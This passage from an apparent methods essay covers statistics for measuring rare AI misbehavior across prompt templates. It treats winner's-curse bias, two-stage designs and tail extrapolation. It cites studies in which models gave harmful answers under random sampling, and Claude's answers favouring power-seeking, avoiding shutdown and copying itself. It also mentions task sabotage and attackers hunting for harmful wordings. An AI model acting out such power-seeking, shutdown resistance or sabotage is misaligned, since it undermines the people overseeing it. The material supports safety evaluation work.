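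In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the two-sided approach to 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, conformity and Machiavellianism, but not refusal or sycophancy. They released rubrics and 8,376 items, which GPT-4o wrote to match specified limits. GPT-5.1 then assigned limits to each item without seeing the originals. Its limits matched the originals exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level on a seven-level scale for 83.2%.

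These figures measure how consistently language models apply the rubrics, not whether the limits are right, and the paper doesn't estimate any model's tendencies. Errors of one level could matter if the evaluator wants to detect small differences between templates. The limits are also all one-sided, with each item designed to catch either too much of a tendency or too little. If the limits are right, an ordinary 2PL would be enough for each item, with the direction reversed for half of them.

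### Cells that hold a probability

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same template and request can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. The cell for template i and request j then has a refusal probability pᵢⱼ, and a single run gives one random outcome with that probability. The natural score for template i is its average refusal probability over the J requests, Sᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ.

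With this definition, random variation in the cells that the evaluator hasn't run no longer contributes to the error. In our accuracy example, that variation alone moved a template's score by about 2 points. But the results the evaluator already has are no longer exact, so even a complete grid with one run per cell gives only an estimate.

Some randomness remains at temperature zero because of differences in hardware and software. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their measurements, a model's result typically changed on 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of the TruthfulQA items. The TruthfulQA rate is higher because its scorer compares a similarity score with a cutoff, and a small change in the text can move the score across it. If a cell gives one of its two possible results with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A rate of 2.8% would therefore result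 if p were about 1.4% or 98.6% in every cell.

Repeating cells is usually a poor way to estimate a template score. Suppose the chances of refusal average 50% across requests, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Running ten different requests once each gives a plain average with a standard error of 15.8 points, while running five requests twice each gives 18.4. Repeats help more when the evaluator wants to separate randomness from interactions, as in the small test block in the previous section.

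Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show how to fit a 2PL to single results, repeated runs and probabilities together. For each cell, let W be the number of observations and Y their sum. Their method maximizes

Σ [Yᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + (Wᵢⱼ − Yᵢⱼ) ln(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

PromptEval maximizes this sum with W = 1 and Y equal to 0 or 1. Three refusals in five runs would give Y = 3 and W = 5, and a single probability of 0.6 would give Y = 0.6 and W = 1.

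The formula also works for fractions because the fit depends on the differences Y − Wp, which average to zero at the true parameters as long as p is the correct average, even if Y contains values other than 0 and 1. PromptEval could use partial-credit grades directly instead of rounding them. If the software accepts only 0 or 1, the evaluator can enter a grade of 0.3 as a success with weight 0.3 and a failure with weight 0.7.

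In simulations with 100 models and 100 items, Takayama and Shimizu got the most accurate estimates from probabilities alone. Adding single-run results for every model made the estimates worse, despite the extra data, because the formula gave these noisier results the same weight as the probabilities. The size of the advantage depends on their assumption that probabilities are less noisy than single-run results.

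Uneven repeats can cause a related problem when templates and requests interact. Ten runs of one unusual request would count as ten separate pieces of evidence about the template, although they mostly show its effect on that request. An evaluator could reduce this problem by entering each cell's average result with a weight of 1.

All the measurements must also have the same average. Takayama and Shimizu applied their method to MMLU, combining one leaderboard's probabilities for the correct answer with another's record of right and wrong answers. For the 22 models on both leaderboards, the right-or-wrong records usually gave higher ability estimates. Much of the gap arose because the first leaderboard scores the probability of the correct answer, while the second scores only whether the most likely answer is correct. A model that gives the correct option a 60% chance gets 0.6 on the first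 and 1 on the second.

The same mismatch could occur with refusals. A model that refuses a request in 70% of ordinary conversations might refuse it every time at temperature zero, so an evaluator shouldn't combine results from the two settings as if they measured the same thing. Most evaluators will also have to estimate the chance of refusal from repeated runs, because a refusal can be worded many ways and the model doesn't compute a single probability for all of them. A multiple-choice answer, by contrast, can be a single letter whose probability the model computes directly.

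## What if the behavior is rare, or only the worst template matters?

Some of the behavior evaluators worry about most, such as sabotaging a task, may occur in fewer than 1% of runs. In our grid of 100 templates and 500 requests, a misbehavior rate of 0.5% means 250 bad cells out of 50,000. A sample of 1,000 cells would contain about five of them. At a rate of 0.1%, the sample would contain one on average, and the chance of seeing none is 0.999^1000, or 37%.

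Five events are enough for a rough estimate of the mean. The 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which is narrow in percentage points but spans a factor of seven. If the sample contains no events, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the mean is below 0.3%. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would add about ten false events to the five real ones expected at a rate of 0.5%, so someone should read every flagged answer.

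Differences between templates are much harder to estimate, because each cell carries little information about log-odds when the behavior is rare. Halving the odds lowers a 50% rate to 33%, which means 1.7 fewer expected events in a template's ten cells. At a 0.5% rate, halving the odds means only 0.025 fewer. The Fisher information in a cell, p(1 − p) in the Rasch model, is about 50 times smaller at 0.5% than at 50%, so 1,000 cells at 0.5% provide about as much information about log-odds as 20 cells at 50%.

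Even pooling templates doesn't provide enough data to reliably detect a doubling of the rate. With 500 cells on each side, as in the comparison of templates with and without a colon, the difference in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.9, while doubling the rate changes the log-odds by only 0.7.

### Thinly spread or concentrated?

The same 0.5% average can come from very different pools. Every template might misbehave in 0.5% of runs, or two templates might do so in 25% of runs and the rest never. Both pools produce five events on average in 1,000 cells, but the events fall differently:

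| Pool | Chance that a bad template shows nothing in 10 cells | Templates with at least one event | Templates with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 templates at 0.5% | 95% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Ten templates at 5%, the rest at 0% | 60% | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Two templates at 25%, the rest at 0% | 6% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The last two columns are expected numbers. You will usually detect a template with a 25% rate but miss one with a 5% rate. Two events under one template strongly hint at concentration, since that would happen only about 10% of the time if every template had a 0.5% rate. Two events on the same request hint even more strongly that the request is the problem, because balanced sampling runs each request only twice.

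Seeing no events in ten cells for one template is weak evidence that its rate is low. A template with a true rate of 26% would still produce this result about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 runs with no events.

If the behavior appears in none of the 1,000 cells, its mean rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But a mean of 0.3% could come from one template at 30% and 99 at zero. The 26% bound also applies to the worst template in this case, because a template with a higher rate would probably have shown the behavior at least once.

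Misbehavior can also be rare within a single cell. Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) by giving five open models 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, where a model always outputs its most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Running a grid once at temperature zero would miss most of this risk.

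Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewrites of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This makes it more plausible that harmful answers come mostly from a few templates than that every template has the same small rate.

### Templates with no events

A template whose cells are all clean has no finite Rasch estimate, as Chen and colleagues point out for any row of identical results. Ten clean cells have a probability of 90% if the template's rate is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%, so the likelihood keeps rising as the template's level falls toward minus infinity.

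With five events in the sample, at least 95 of the 100 templates and at least 495 of the 500 requests have no events. An unpenalized fit can almost always reproduce all 1,000 results exactly by giving extreme values to the few templates and requests that had events. It would then predict a rate of zero for most of the pool, based on only ten results per template.

A prior makes the estimates finite. Suppose we assume that the templates' log-odds follow a bell curve centered on a rate of 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1. This puts 95% of the templates between 0.07% and 3.4%. If we ignore differences between requests, the most probable rate for a template with ten cells is:

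| Events in 10 cells | Plain average | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 5.5% |

These estimates are sensible if the prior is right. But if two templates have true rates of 25% and the rest have true rates of zero, each bad template will typically show two or three events, and its estimate will be about five to nine times too low. A bad template that shows no events gets the same estimate as all the safe ones. The evaluator could try to learn the shape of the prior from the data, but five events are too few to distinguish a bell curve from a pool with two extreme templates.

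Shared covariates can hide a dangerous template in the same way. Suppose 50 templates contain a colon, and one of them misbehaves in 25% of runs for a reason unrelated to the colon. If that template shows two events in its ten cells and the other 49 show none, the group has two events in 500 cells. A version of PromptEval with the colon as its only covariate would predict a rate of about 0.4% for every template in the group, so the dangerous template's estimated score would be 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.4%, or about 0.8%.

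Covariates help when the rare behavior is associated with a measured feature of the templates. If ten templates claim that the task is urgent, and the model misbehaves in 5% of runs with each, their 100 cells will contain at least one event 99% of the time. But the evaluator has to choose the feature beforehand, because with only about five events, the affected templates can easily share some feature by chance.

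### Why the estimated worst template is biased

The worst template is hard to estimate even when the behavior is common. Polo and colleagues found PromptEval less accurate at the extreme quantiles than at the median, and the worst template is more extreme than those quantiles.

Suppose the true rates follow a bell curve around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The worst of 100 templates then has a true rate of about 27.5%. With ten cells per template, the plain averages have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the highest one will usually be 50% or 60%.

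The template with that average is probably not the worst one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the highest of K noisy measurements overstates the truth:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between templates, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 for 100 draws. In our example, h² is 9/169, or about 5%, and the overstatement is about 31 points. A template with a measured rate of 53% would have a true rate of about 22% on average, barely worse than a template picked at random.

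Strong pooling understates the worst rate in the pool, whereas plain averages exaggerate it. The best correction for each template moves its plain average 95% of the way back to 20%, so the template that looks worst gets an estimate of about 22%. That estimate is right on average for that template, but the true worst template has a rate of 27.5%.

Calculating the expected maximum from the estimated standard deviation between templates doesn't help much. As with accuracy, ten cells per template are too few to estimate that standard deviation precisely. It could be anywhere from 0 to about 7 points, so the worst template's rate could be anywhere from 20% to about 38%.

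Model leaderboards show the same bias on a smaller scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured it in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked model's score was off by 2.4 points on average. Their correction repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks, reranks the models, and measures how much the winner's new score exceeds its original one. This reduced the error to 0.7 points.

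That correction relies on every model having results for many tasks. It also can't help with rare misbehavior, because if a template's ten sampled cells contain no misbehavior, resampling them will never produce any.

Choosing a single template can be unreliable even with far more cells. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (June 2026) tested 20 prompts on three small open models with questions from GSM8K and MMLU. For each model and benchmark, it ran every prompt on the same random sample of 50, 100 or 200 questions, and repeated this with five different samples.

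In 11 of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only two of the five draws. In two others, a different prompt ranked first in each draw, and one of these used 200 questions per prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU with 200 questions, the rankings from different draws had an average correlation of 0.86, but only one of the ten pairs of draws had the same top prompt.

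The study gives figures for the most accurate prompt but not for the worst. It reports that clearly bad prompts were easy to identify and that most changes in ranking were among prompts with similar scores. A template that misbehaves far more than the rest should therefore be easier to find than the best of many good ones.

To find the worst template, one could reverse the study's rule by adding the margin for noise instead of subtracting it, then looking for the highest result. But the rule calculates the margin from how much a template's scores vary, so a template with no observed events would get a margin of zero.

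### A two-stage design

An evaluator can avoid much of this bias by using some cells to find suspicious templates and different cells to estimate their rates. With a budget of 1,000 cells, the design could work like this:

1. Run every template on seven requests, balanced over the categories of request. This takes 700 cells.
2. Mark every template that had an event as a suspect. If there are too many, keep the ones with the most events.
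3. Divide the other 300 cells among the suspects, using randomly chosen requests that they haven't run yet.
4. Estimate each suspect's rate from its new cells alone.

Suppose the first stage produces four suspect templates, and each is then tested on 75 new cells. One had two events in its first seven cells and has 19 in the new ones, so its estimated rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 36%. Another had one event in its first seven cells, a rate of 14%, but has none in the new ones, which puts the upper bound on its rate at about 4%.

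The first-stage results determined which templates got more cells, so including those results would bias the estimates upward. The evaluator can still count each first-stage result for its own request, which makes up 1/500 of the template's score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also recommends that researchers who choose a prompt for labeling texts keep the results used for selection separate from those used for estimation.

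Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate version in SIREN. They split the test items many times, use one part of each split to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and average over the splits, so every item can serve both purposes. But their theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so its intervals don't automatically apply when an evaluator picks the highest-scoring template. A single split into two stages gives each suspect template a valid interval without that condition.

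Reporting only the highest of the four new estimates brings back some bias. If all four templates had a true rate of 25%, the highest estimate would be about 5 points too high on average. Reporting all four, with slightly wider intervals, avoids this.

The main choice is how to divide the budget:

| First stage | Second stage | Chance of missing a template at 25% | Chance of missing a template at 5% | New cells for each of four suspects |
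|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 24% | 77% | 125 |
| 700 | 300 | 13% | 70% | 75 |
| 900 | 100 | 8% | 63% | 25 |

No way of splitting 1,000 cells between the two stages reliably finds templates that produce the behavior 5% of the time. To detect each of them with 95% probability, the first stage would need 59 cells per template, or 5,900 in total. For templates that produce it 1% of the time, the first stage would need about 29,900 cells, which is 60% of the grid. The second stage gives sound estimates for the suspects, but it can't show that the other templates are safe.

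The design also works badly when the behavior is common and the templates differ only slightly. In the example with rates around 20%, about four fifths of the templates would have at least one event in the first stage. The four with the most events would have an average true rate of about 21%, so the second stage would mainly show that their rates are close to the average.

An evaluator could use UCB-E, the adaptive search that Zhou and colleagues used to find the best template, to find the worst one instead, but would still need new cells to estimate that template's rate.

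### Extrapolating from the upper tail

When even the worst cells misbehave only occasionally, recording each result as a 1 or a 0 loses most of the useful information. A request that produces a bad answer 1% of the time is far more dangerous than one that does so once in a million runs, but both will usually get a 0. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behavior. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

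The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries at or above it.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, though not all, the upper tail approaches the shape that produces this line.

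A simple case with two measured points shows how the forecast works. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 2/3. A straight line means that it falls by the same factor for every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
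|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% (forecast) |

The tail method forecasts how bad the worst query in a larger sample will be, without identifying that query. PromptEval and matrix completion instead predict particular missing cells in a grid, using other results for the same template or request. The tail method uses only the ten highest scores, whereas a model fitted to a whole grid depends heavily on its ordinary cells.

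Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing their method with a bell curve fitted to all the scores. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the chance that each of four Claude models from 2024 would produce a specific harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

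The tail method's typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the bell curve. The tail method came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It underestimated the truth 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

In another experiment, closer to a grid of templates, they generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For each question, they forecast the highest chance of the misaligned answer under any system prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no system prompt in the small sample had pushed that chance above 50%, the errors were 14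 points for their method and 18 for the bell curve.

Those forecasts were for single questions. The two methods had similar errors when each system prompt's results were summarized over ten questions, which is closer to a template score. The evidence for using the tail method is therefore weaker for template scores than for single cells.

Measuring the probabilities can also take many runs. For a fixed sentence or a multiple-choice answer, the evaluator can use the model's own probabilities. For free text, the evaluator has to generate many answers to each query. In a smaller test of this kind, Jones and colleagues generated 100 answers per query, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful answer. With 1,000 runs, we could try only ten queries 100 times each, which is too few queries to extrapolate from the tail.

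Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by generating answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, so the average still estimates the original model's rate. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model available only through an API.

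The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates, and they can change a lot depending on which ten queries are at the top of the sample. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt to the model's answers.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues show how much the choice of distribution matters in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Their method works toward a rare event in stages. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the prompts and generates variations of them, three stages reach behavior with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The method needs a graded measure of severity, such as the length of an answer, because a score of 0 or 1 can't rank harmless answers by how close they came to being harmful.

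Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of excessively long answers and, on open models, of repetitive ones too, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, so they warn against reading these numbers as rates in actual use.

### Templates outside the pool

No estimate over a fixed pool of templates bounds how often the model misbehaves under a template outside the pool. Even if an evaluator ran the full grid and found no misbehavior in 50,000 cells, the model could still misbehave every time under a new template.

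Suppose the 100 templates are a random sample from a larger population, and the full grid shows that each has a rate below 1%. We can then be 95% confident that at most 3% of the population has a rate of 1% or more, but those templates could have rates anywhere from 1% to 100%. Someone looking for a harmful wording also won't choose templates at random.
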